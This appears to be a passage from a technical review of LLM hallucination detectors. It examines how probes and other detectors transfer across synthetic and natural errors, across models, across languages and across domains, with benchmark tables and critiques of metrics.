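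In a separate check, the researchers examined 200 flagged cases from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 as real errors. In one, the reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3, when it used Phi-2. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

### Where transfer is weaker

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven detectors on responses in which people had marked the unsupported words. One of them, FAVA, was trained on synthetic errors. It had an F1 of only 0.235 on FAVABench, a set of real model responses from the same project as FAVA. (Belikova and Rykov list FAVABench as synthetic, but Huang and Lane describe its test responses as model outputs that people annotated.) The best detector reached only 0.327 on FAVABench, so the dataset is hard for all seven detectors, and FAVA's low score isn't clear evidence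 that training on synthetic errors transfers poorly to real ones.

FAVA did much better on RAGTruth's summaries, which contain natural errors. Its F1 was 0.761, compared with 0.541 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. However, only about 3% of the words in these summaries are unsupported, and the scoring appears to give a detector credit for marking nothing in a correct response, so a detector that rarely flagged anything could also score well.

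The PsiloQA detector was trained on examples of which 96% contain errors, and it flags far too much text when errors are rare. Its F1 was 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM, where about a third of the words are unsupported, but 0.072 on RAGTruth's question answering, where 4% are. GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 and 0.603 on the same two sets. Inserting errors into nearly every training example could cause the same problem, but researchers can avoid it by including more correct text.

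Training a detector on natural errors doesn't guarantee that it will work on other datasets either. A detector trained on RAGTruth's human annotations had an F1 of 0.835 on new RAGTruth summaries but 0.323 on FaithBench, another set of summaries written by language models. All the errors in both datasets are natural, but the datasets differ in how often errors occur and in how annotators marked them.

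## Claims written by a different model from the one that checks them

Researchers use the word "cross-model" for two different tests. In both, model A has a detector built on it and model B writes the text. In a foreign-text test, A reads B's text and the detector scores A's activations:

text by B → model A → A's activations → classifier trained on A → score

In a foreign-activations test, B processes its own text and the classifier from A receives B's activations:

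text by B → model B → B's activations → classifier trained on A → score

Detectors often do well on foreign text, while ordinary probes do little better than guessing on foreign activations.

### Reading another model's text

For each of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on the model's own long answers, then used it to score the other four models' answers to the same prompts. ROC-AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. The prompts and labelling method stayed the same, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of which model wrote the answers.

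Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. On 224 answers by Llama 3.1 8B, the probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.933 and the 8B model's own probe scored 0.910, so any advantage the 8B model had from reading its own text was too small to make up the difference. Larger models also have larger adapters, so their higher scores may not be due only to greater knowledge.

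All the probes did worse on text by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that smaller checkers can't confirm. Label errors are another possible cause, because they could lower even a perfect detector's score more when the writer is more accurate. In the test with planted errors, the labelling model wrongly flagged 15.8% of true entities. At that rate, if 40 of a writer's 100 entities are false, about 9 of the 49 labelled as hallucinations are true, and a perfect detector would score about 0.90. If only 10 are false, about 14 of the 24 labelled as hallucinations are true, and the same detector would score 0.71.

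The UHead dataset in the nine-dataset suite is also a foreign-text test, because Mistral 7B wrote its claims and Vazhentsev and colleagues ran their detectors on other models. These are the ROC-AUC results:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Sequence probability | 0.699 | 0.688 | 0.662 |
| Verbalised check | 0.728 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
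| Verbalised check with search | 0.727 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

A comparison with AC-WH suggests that INTRA scores low on UHead for some reason other than the claims being written by a different model. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the AC-WH claims but not the UHead claims, while Ministral and Phi wrote neither. If INTRA worked better on Llama's own text, its score should fall more on Llama than on the other two models between AC-WH and UHead. It fell by 0.07 on Llama, 0.09 on Ministral and 0.08 on Phi. Sequence probability, which depends directly on the choice of words, hardly changed on Llama (0.700 and 0.699).

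This comparison doesn't rule out every effect of authorship, because all three versions of INTRA were trained on claims made from Llama's answers and may have learned features of Llama's text.

### An exception in mathematics

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found a much larger drop for one model's solutions. Their detector, TokenHD, is a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned to score each token of a solution for reasoning mistakes. They trained it on maths solutions by GPT-4o-mini and tested it on four models' solutions to competition problems from the Math-500 set.

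The version with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.65 for finding the wrong tokens in flawed solutions by GPT-4o-mini. It held up well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, but its F1 fell to 0.41 on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers added Gemini's maths solutions to the training data, along with programming solutions by Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. F1 on Gemini's maths rose by only 0.01, so unfamiliarity with Gemini's writing is probably not the main problem.

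The same extra data helped much more on programming. On the Code-Elo benchmark, it raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.68 for Gemini's solutions and from 0.49 to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini's. Since GPT-4o-mini's text was already familiar, much of this gain probably came from training on code.

Gemini's mathematical mistakes may be subtler, or they may take up less of each solution, which alone would lower F1. Suppose the detector flags 70% of wrong tokens and 2% of correct ones. If 5% of tokens are wrong, its F1 is 0.67, but if 1.5% are wrong, it is 0.46. Comparing ROC-AUC across the models that wrote the solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

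### Moving a classifier to another model's activations

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a foreign-activations test, in which a probe trained on one model's hidden states is run on another's. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, whose hidden states have the same length, so the probes needed no conversion. The researchers trained three types of probe (SAPLMA, difference-of-means and one that predicts semantic entropy) on answers to questions from seven benchmarks. All three types did well on the model they were trained on but fell to near chance on the other two models.

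Two models can both separate true claims from false ones but represent the difference in incompatible ways. Suppose each model's hidden state has only two numbers. Model A represents true claims as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0), while model B uses (0, 1) and (0, −1). A classifier that uses only the first number works perfectly on A, but it can't separate true from false claims on B, where that number is always 0.

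In general, if B's hidden states were a rotated copy of A's, with h(B) = R·h(A), a classifier with weights w would compute

w·h(B) = w·(R·h(A)) = (Rᵀw)·h(A)

It would therefore measure A's states along the direction Rᵀw instead of w. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they are almost perpendicular.

Real models seem to differ by more than a rotation. A rotation would leave each answer's nearest neighbours unchanged, but Deng and colleagues found that two models shared only 3% to 11% of an answer's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Part of the difference may arise because each model wrote its own answers to the questions.

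The probes in Deng and colleagues' test probably stopped working because the activations changed. That test changed both the writer and the activations, whereas Obeso and colleagues changed only the writer and lost little accuracy. When model A reads model B's text, the classifier still receives A's activations, in the form it learned to use, so the two results are compatible.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the model the same, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. Ordinary probes averaged 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 when the researchers kept the benchmarks the same and tested on a new family of models. The probes had learned something useful, but it was specific to one model's activations. The comparison isn't exact, because the training sets differed between the two experiments.

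### CHORD and a simpler alternative

Deng and colleagues' remedy, also called CHORD, uses relations between parts of the hidden states. It pads the states of different models to the same length, selects several layers and tokens, and cuts each state into blocks, which become the points of a graph. The links record how far apart two blocks are in the model and how similar their contents are. An attention network combines this information into a score.

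Relations between hidden states may transfer better because rotating all the states preserves the distance and angle between any two of them. However, CHORD also uses the contents of the blocks, which depend on each model's coordinates. As a further safeguard, each training step treats one of the training models as unseen and favours changes to the detector that also help on that model.

In the main test, the researchers trained on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested on the third. These are the average ROC-AUCs over eight models and seven benchmarks:

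| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 |
| CHORD without the training safeguard | 0.727 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.715 |
| CHORD without relation-based attention | 0.708 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 |
| Four ordinary probes | 0.50–0.52 |

InterrogateLLM, semantic entropy and perplexity need no training, so they have no classifier to transfer. CHORD beats InterrogateLLM, the best of them, by 0.09, but removing either of its main components eliminates most or all of that lead. The researchers did not test CHORD on a new model and a new benchmark at the same time.

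Users can often get a detector for a new model more simply than with CHORD. CHORD needs the new model's hidden states, and anyone with access to them can run existing labelled text through the model and train an ordinary probe on the activations. Obeso and colleagues did this with Mistral Small 24B, and training the probe on text by Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral's own changed ROC-AUC by no more than 0.02. None of the ten methods that Deng and colleagues compared with CHORD works this way. CHORD avoids retraining for each model, but whether it is more accurate than a retrained probe remains untested.

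### When the writer knows more than the checker

A checker with no outside evidence can't confirm a fact it has never learned. How much this matters depends partly on how it scores unfamiliar claims. Suppose a checker knows the facts behind 60% of claims, whether true or false, and judges those claims perfectly. If it gives the other 40% a middle score, it misranks only some pairs in which both claims are unfamiliar, and its ROC-AUC is 0.92. If it scores every unfamiliar claim as high as a known falsehood, its ROC-AUC drops to 0.80, because it can't distinguish unfamiliar true claims from false ones.

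On UHead, GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 without search, well above all the smaller models, though GPT-4o's labels may be biased in its favour. Search raised the verbalised check's score by 0.08 on Ministral and 0.11 on Phi, but made no difference on Llama. The gains suggest that Ministral and Phi had difficulty partly because they lacked knowledge.

A checker needs less knowledge of its own when it is given the evidence, as in HalluPeer, where the reviewed paper supplies the facts. A mathematical solution also contains much of what is needed to check it. On GPT-4o-mini's solutions to Math-500, the smallest version of TokenHD, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger. But TokenHD was trained for this task and QwQ-32B was not, so part of TokenHD's advantage may come from learning which words the labelling models tend to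 mark.

### Models judging their own claims

A model might accept its own false claims more readily than another model's. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) provide limited evidence on this in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4 write news reports from prompts with deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 1,337 claims by hand, checked them through web searches and asked both models to judge every claim. The table covers the false claims. Its last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out cases where the model gave no verdict.

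| Judge | Writer | False claims | No verdict | Accepted as true | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 532 | 297 | 29 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 537 | 217 | 8 | 3% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 537 | 274 | 10 | 4% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 532 | 375 | 8 | 5% |

Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4o and GLM-4 each made more errors when checking their own claims than when checking the other's. The raw counts support this, but among false claims that received a verdict, only GPT-4o accepted its own more often. GLM-4 accepted its own slightly less often, though the difference is too small to mean much. The 29 claims that GPT-4o wrongly accepted come from at most 47 reports, and several may repeat the same error.

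The prompts didn't identify who had written each claim, so GPT-4o was not favouring text labelled as its own. It may have made up details that it also judged plausible. If so, a second model would be a better checker, as it was for the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. A better test of leniency would use errors that models make unprompted, and have another model reword each claim before it is judged. If the leniency remained, shared false beliefs would be a more likely cause than a preference for familiar wording.

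## Claims in languages other than English

X-Fact is the only dataset in the nine-dataset suite with claims outside English, and detectors do badly on it. The table gives the ROC-AUC scores that Vazhentsev and colleagues report for its 25 languages together:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.583 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
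| Perplexity | 0.576 | 0.613 | 0.550 |
| Sequence probability | 0.535 | 0.478 | 0.458 |
| Verbalised check | 0.519 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Verbalised check with search | 0.733 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With Llama, INTRA has its lowest score of the nine datasets on this one, but with Ministral and Phi it scores lower on AVeriTeC. GPT-4.1 without search also has its lowest score on this dataset, at 0.628.

Among the methods that don't use search, mean token entropy is the best or joint best on all three smaller models. This is surprising, because it gives nearly the same score to two claims that differ only in the last word. Its scores may reflect the language of a claim rather than whether the claim is true. If a model's entropy is higher on Tamil than on Portuguese, and more of the Tamil claims are false, entropy would rank many false claims above true ones even if it didn't separate true claims from false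 ones within either language.

### A probable error in the search results

The X-Fact scores for the check with search are very probably a copying error. They are much better than the rest, but in the paper's tables both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are exactly the same as on Common Claims for all three models.

The PR-AUC doesn't fit X-Fact either. About 65% of X-Fact's claims are false, judging by the PR-AUCs of methods that barely beat guessing. A check that answers only TRUE or FALSE and has a ROC-AUC of 0.733 would have a PR-AUC of at least 0.77 on those claims. The table for Llama gives 0.670, which is about right for a dataset where half the claims are false, as in Common Claims.

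If this is a copying error, the effect of search on X-Fact is unknown, and the check's average over the nine datasets is also affected. For example, if the true X-Fact score were 0.60, the average on Llama would be 0.762 instead of 0.777.

### Refusals

Vazhentsev and colleagues report that the verbalised check refused to answer, or did something similar, in up to 58% of cases with non-English input. They don't give separate figures for each language or explain how they scored the refusals.

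The way refusals are scored could change the ROC-AUC a great deal. Suppose a check refuses to judge 58% of claims and judges 75% of the rest correctly, with the same rates for true and false claims. Leaving out the refusals gives a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Scoring them halfway between TRUE and FALSE lowers it to 0.67, and counting them all as TRUE lowers it to about 0.60.

Even so, refusals alone can't explain the score of 0.519 on Llama. Under the harshest of these rules, a check with that score would still be right on only 55% of the claims it answered.

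Language may not be the only reason for the refusals. When Bakke and Heggelund let Llama 3.1 8B leave English claims from AVeriTeC undecided, it did so for 47% of them. Political subject matter could also contribute to the refusals on X-Fact.

### Five languages with enough claims

For the five languages with enough claims, Vazhentsev and colleagues compared sequence probability, perplexity, claim-conditioned probability, INTRA and the verbalised check.

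| Language | Best method | ROC-AUC | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Claim-conditioned probability | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Romanian | Claim-conditioned probability | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Tamil | Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Georgian | INTRA | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Portuguese | Sequence probability | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of detector matters for each language, but chance could produce similar gaps, and they used a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.10. If a language had 100 claims, 65 of them false, the standard error of one ROC-AUC would be about 0.06. With five equally good methods whose errors were independent, the best would then score about 0.09 above the rest on average. The actual gaps are between 0.04 and 0.10. Chance gaps would be smaller in practice, because all five methods score the same claims and probably make some of the same mistakes,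 but the evidence that a particular method suits a particular language is still weak.

The paper links the success of claim-conditioned probability in Indonesian and Romanian to their Latin script. Portuguese also uses the Latin script, but a different method performed best in that language.

Pooling the languages may understate how well the detectors work. The five methods average roughly 0.60 within these five languages, compared with 0.54 on all of X-Fact with Llama. The other 20 languages may be harder, but scores may also not be comparable between languages. Language models often split words into more tokens in languages that are rare in their training data. Sequence probability, which tends to flag longer claims, would therefore score most claims in those languages as more likely to be false, even if they expressed the same facts as claims in English.

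### The same facts in five languages

Datta and colleagues asked models the same factual questions in five languages. They took facts from T-REx, a collection based on Wikipedia, and made about 2,400 to 2,500 questions for each of three tasks, which were naming a place's capital, its country or its official language. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate the names from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For example, Llama 3.3 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but answered wrongly in the other three languages.

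The researchers added multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities from Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions that doesn't include Urdu. They tested two kinds of probe on the model's last layer at the first token of its answer, one using self-attention outputs and the other using fully connected activations. In the main test, they trained a separate probe for each language, task and model on 80% of the answers and tested it on the other 20%.

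Each model writes a new answer in each language, so the answers differ even though the facts are the same. A change in detection between languages could therefore come from different kinds of error as well as from the language itself.

To compare the fall in detection with the fall in the models' own accuracy, Datta and colleagues define the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio for a language L:

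TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy(English) − accuracy(L)| / |ROC-AUC(English) − ROC-AUC(L)| )

A TPHR of 0 means that accuracy and ROC-AUC changed by the same number of points, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much. For Mistral 24B on capitals, accuracy falls from 80% in English to 29% in Bengali, while the ROC-AUC of the fully connected probe rises from 0.76 to 0.77. The ratio is 51 points to 1, so TPHR is 1.71.

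TPHR has two weaknesses. It ignores the direction of each change, so a detector that improves by five points gets the same value as one that worsens by five. It is also unstable when detection hardly changes. Over 20 random splits of the data, the probe in the Mistral example averaged 0.742 in English and 0.737 in Bengali. This gap of half a point is smaller than the reported standard error of two to three points. With the same fall in accuracy, it would give a TPHR of 2.0, while a gap of three points would give 1.2.

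### Measuring both falls from the level of guessing

Datta and colleagues also report percentage drops, which are misleading in another way because the measures have different chance levels. Accuracy can fall to nearly zero on open questions, but guessing gives 25% on questions with four options. A useless detector still has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is a drop of only 38%, although the detector is now no better than chance.

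The table measures each loss from the level of guessing. It uses the published averages over the four models, with the fully connected probe as the detector:

| Task | Accuracy, English → Bengali | Skill lost | ROC-AUC, English → Bengali | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% → 28% | 64% | 0.79 → 0.74 | 17% |
| Countries | 78% → 28% | 64% | 0.84 → 0.82 | 6% |
| Official languages | 81% → 31% | 62% | 0.83 → 0.82 | 3% |
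| Science, multiple choice | 61% → 42% | 53% | 0.80 → 0.66 | 47% |
| Humanities, multiple choice | 66% → 42% | 59% | 0.79 → 0.62 | 59% |

The main finding holds for the open questions, where detection performance falls much less than accuracy. It doesn't hold for multiple-choice questions in Bengali, where the two fall by similar amounts in science and by the same amount in the humanities.

The probes may have relied on a shortcut for countries and official languages. All questions in a task have the same form, and a random split allows the same country to be the answer in both training and test data. A probe could learn, for example, that the model is usually right when it answers "India". This shortcut would help less on capitals, where answers seldom repeat, and detection performance did fall more there.

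Scores fell more for two methods that need no training than for the probe. On Bengali claims about capital cities, a simple version of SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.74 to 0.66 and semantic entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Their margins above 0.5 shrank by 33% and 48%, respectively.

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is more stable because a detector chooses between only two options, while a model writing an answer chooses from a large vocabulary. As evidence, they report that on capitals, the entropy of Mistral 24B's first token rises from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. The entropy of the probes' outputs shows no comparable rise. On countries, for example, it is 0.30 in English and 0.34 in Urdu for the fully connected probe.

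However, low entropy shows only that a probe is confident. Mistral 7B answered just 7% of the country questions correctly in Hindi, so a probe could be confident by classifying every answer as incorrect. The probe had an output entropy of 0.07 on these questions, but a ROC-AUC of only 0.66.

### Less reliable labels outside English

Datta and colleagues counted an answer to an open question as correct if it contained the reference answer. To test this rule, a person checked 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers for each task and language. On the capitals task, the person agreed with the rule for 90% of English answers but only 80% to 82% of answers in the other languages.

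Outside English, most of the rule's mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because their spelling differed from the reference. One Bengali answer, for instance, spelled Kingstown slightly differently. In English, the rule's mistakes were typically wrong answers marked correct. For example, it accepted an answer naming Hancock as the seat of Houghton County because the reference answer, "Houghton", appeared in the county's name.

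These mistakes could account for much of the fall in accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's measured accuracy on capitals was 86% in English and 37% in Bengali. If all the mistakes went in the typical direction, its true accuracy would be about 76% in English and 55% in Bengali, reducing the gap from 49 points to 21. These estimates are rough because each check covered only 50 answers. Wrong labels also tend to pull ROC-AUC towards 0.5, so detection outside English may be better than it appears.

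### Probes that learn only from English

Detection carries over to other languages much less well when the probe is trained only on English. The table gives the self-attention probe's average ROC-AUC on capitals. Its score in English is 0.80.

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
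| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The paper reports that with English-only training, scores in the other languages are 22% to 35% lower than in English. Measured relative to chance, the loss is 60% in German and 93% in Urdu. Training on all five languages closes most of the gap, bringing each score within 0.03 of the score from a probe trained only on that language.

Datta and colleagues explain the failure with an example in which each answer's hidden state is a single number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and correct ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and correct ones around −10. A probe could easily separate correct from wrong answers within either language, but one trained on English would misjudge nearly every Urdu answer. A complete reversal like this would give a ROC-AUC near 0, but the actual scores are just above 0.5, which suggests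 that the direction a probe learns in English has little to do with truth in Urdu.

The probes transfer much better on multiple-choice questions. In Bengali, the self-attention probe trained only on English scored 0.62 on science and 0.60 on the humanities, each 0.02 below a probe trained on Bengali. The probes use the first token of the answer, which is A, B, C or D in every language for multiple-choice questions but is in the local script for capitals. The change of script may therefore explain part of the failure on capitals. Transfer was best for German, which shares the Latin alphabet with English.

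Using more of the answer didn't solve the problem. In three of the models, the researchers averaged the self-attention outputs over up to ten tokens. Probes trained only on English then scored 0.58 on capitals in Urdu, compared with 0.74 for probes trained on Urdu.

### Why the two studies disagree

The training data explains much of the conflict for the trained probes. The probes that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested on X-Fact were trained on English claims. With Llama, they score between 0.50 and 0.58, similar to the 0.52 to 0.62 that Datta and colleagues found on capitals with English-only training.

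This can't explain the low scores of the verbalised check and GPT-4.1, which had no such training. X-Fact also contains the kind of public claims that are hard in English. INTRA does slightly worse on AVeriTeC than on X-Fact with both Ministral and Phi, so language may not add much difficulty for those two models. But GPT-4.1's score falls from 0.767 on AVeriTeC to 0.628 on X-Fact. Language could be responsible, but so could local subjects or differences in how the fact-checkers labelled claims.

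The tasks also differ. Datta and colleagues scored answers that a model had just written to questions of a familiar form, whereas X-Fact requires a detector to judge a statement from another source, with no accompanying question. Translating X-Fact into English and rerunning the same detectors would help separate these causes. If the scores rose substantially, language would be a large part of the problem.

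### Translated benchmarks

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-FEVER*, used Google's translation service to put 77,973 true and false claims from three English fact-checking datasets into ten other languages. They asked several models, now old, for a one-word verdict on each claim. The table gives accuracy in five of the languages:

| Language | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
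|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.9% | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| Chinese | 58.3% | 38.8% | 54.5% |
| Bengali | 55.7% | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| Tamil | 55.7% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Amharic | 47.5% | 26.3% | 48.4% |

ChatGPT 3.5 did best in English, as expected, but the other results are hard to interpret. Llama 2 70B's accuracy of 19.5% in Tamil is too low for random guessing. It may have answered "false" to nearly everything in a dataset where most claims are true, or often failed to give a usable verdict. Zhang and colleagues mention that models often added explanations instead of answering in one word. Llama 3.1 8B did worse in English than in Tamil, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring. ROC-AUC would have been more informative than accuracy because a bias towards one verdict doesn't by itself lower ROC-AUC.

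In the same study, Zhang and colleagues told ChatGPT 3.5 the topic of each claim, then added five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages lowered accuracy in all 11 languages, by between 0.8 points in Amharic and 5.5 in Hindi. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points even in English, so the cause was probably poor passages or the way the model used them, and not only difficulty with other languages.

Scores are much higher for the detector that Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, built from statistics of the hidden states at many layers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English question-answering datasets. These are the ROC-AUC results for Mistral 7B on one of them, HaluEval:

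| Language | MultiHaluDet | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.921 |
| Bengali | 0.891 | 0.784 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 |

MultiHaluDet's score above 0.5 falls by 41% between English and Amharic, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. The paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier's training data included the test language, so the Amharic result can't show how well training in English transfers. In experiments by Datta and colleagues, whether a probe worked at all in Urdu depended on whether its training data included Urdu.

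For the second dataset, Alvi and colleagues adapted TriviaQA by pairing each question's reference answer with a wrong answer written by a small model, Gemma 2 2B. A detector could therefore score well by recognising Gemma's style, without judging whether the answer is true. Translation could weaken this clue, because Gemini rewrites both answers. The fall from 0.983 in English to 0.758 in Amharic may be partly due to the loss of these style differences.

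### Synthetic errors in 215 languages

Inserting errors automatically allows tests to cover far more languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, started with questions about Wikipedia articles that could be answered word for word from the text. GPT-5-mini rewrote the correct answers with false names, dates or numbers and marked the changes, producing 5,000 false answers in each of 215 languages. The benchmark measures faithfulness to the article rather than factuality.

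The researchers trained classifiers for 30 European languages to label each token as supported or unsupported, and they report test scores for two, Danish and German. The classifier they chose had an F1 score on unsupported tokens of 0.869 in Danish and 0.863 in German. Another classifier, EuroBERT, scored 0.821 in Danish but only 0.476 in German, although German is much more common in training data. The amount of training data in a language evidently doesn't determine a detector's score by itself.

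Thoresen and Smart then used the chosen classifier to estimate how often models hallucinate. The table gives the share of answers with at least one flagged token:

| Language | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Cogito Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 4% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 12% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 26% | 19% |

The models may really hallucinate more in Icelandic, but Thoresen and Smart warn that the classifier may also raise more false alarms in languages with fewer resources. For example, if only 5% of the Icelandic answers were unfaithful, a classifier that flagged 90% of those and 15% of the faithful ones would flag about 19% of all answers.

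Differences in tokenisation could add to the problem, because the classifier has more chances to flag something wrongly when an answer is split into more tokens. Human labels for a few hundred Icelandic answers would show how much of the difference is real.

### Estimating error rates with a weaker detector

In contrast, Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no apparent correlation between a language's hallucination rate, adjusted for answer length, and the amount of digital text in it. They machine-translated an English hallucination dataset to train a multilingual detector, then ran the detector on long answers by six families of open models in 30 languages. Models produced more hallucinated tokens in high-resource languages because their answers there were longer.

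Human labels and labels from a language model gave similar estimates in the five high-resource languages where the method was checked. This supports the results in those languages, but it can't show how well the detector works in the others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct tokens in every language, but catches 60% of hallucinated tokens in one language and only 30% in another. If 10% of tokens are hallucinated in the first language and 20% in the second, the detector will flag about 10% of tokens in both. A detector that misses more hallucinations in one language can therefore hide a real difference between languages. Extra false alarms in one language can also make the rates look different when they are the same.

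### Test data from local sources

People marked the errors in the multilingual dataset Mu-SHROOM, so its labels don't depend on one model. But Huang and Lane report only one score per detector on it, which doesn't show whether a detector does worse in some languages. Datta and colleagues mention Mu-SHROOM but note that it shares few languages with their study and that its task is to mark spans of text, not judge whole answers.

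Even with human labels, the choice of subject matter can affect the results. A Bengali version of a question about Irion County tests rare knowledge as well as language, because few Bengali writers have reason to mention a small county in the United States. This choice of facts may explain some of the fall in accuracy that Datta and colleagues measured. A fairer comparison would also include facts from Bengali sources, translated into English. If models did better in Bengali than in English on those facts, the origin of the facts would matter more than the language of the question.

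## Whether detectors learn one signal of error or many

Probes trained on English answers did little better than guessing in Urdu, and probes trained on one language model did little better than guessing on another model's activations. One possible explanation is that all of a model's errors share an internal signal, which a probe misses when its training data contains an easier clue. Another is that different kinds of error, such as a wrong birthplace and a misread contract, share no such signal. Developers could train a general probe on varied enough data if the first explanation is right, but they would need new labels for every new use if the second is.

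### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores, and every other cell shows how well a detector trained on one dataset performs on another.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) built such a matrix for six kinds of question. They studied neurons, the units in the feed-forward parts of a model, which process each token separately. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict wrong answers to trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the length of its output weights. They then trained a classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons".

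The general questions come from TriviaQA. The others ask which legal holding fits a court case, whether a financial news sentence is positive or negative, what the answer to a school science question is, whether an act is morally acceptable and whether a program has a security flaw. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

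| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
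| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The second row shows a classifier trained on legal questions. It scores 0.80 on new legal questions, 0.70 on science and between 0.52 and 0.56 on everything else. Across all the classifiers, the average score is 0.783 in the domain they were trained on (the diagonal) and 0.563 in other domains, which is a 78% drop in their advantage over guessing.

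The diagonal also shows how high the scores in each column can go. Even the classifier trained on code reaches only 0.585 on code, so classifiers trained on other domains could not have done much better there even if all six domains shared one signal. Without code, the averages are 0.82 within domains and 0.59 across them, so the gap doesn't depend on code.

Classifiers transfer best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both need structured reasoning, but they are also the only two of the six tests that are multiple-choice. The classifiers may have transferred because the answers had the same format.

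Some transfers were worse than guessing. On the model Nemotron 4B, the code classifier scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons predicting errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another. But both tests have only two possible answers, which allows a simpler explanation. Suppose the model is usually wrong when it answers "yes" about code and usually right when it answers "yes" about morals. A neuron that only tracks the word "yes" would then predict errors in one test and correct answers in the other. Some test sets were also very small. The smallest had 26 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.11.

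The choice of neurons is unstable even within one domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, an average of 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both, which means two sets of 100 would share about 64. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points. The neurons are useful for detecting errors but don't appear to cause them, so finding different neurons in two domains doesn't prove that the errors have different causes.

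### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

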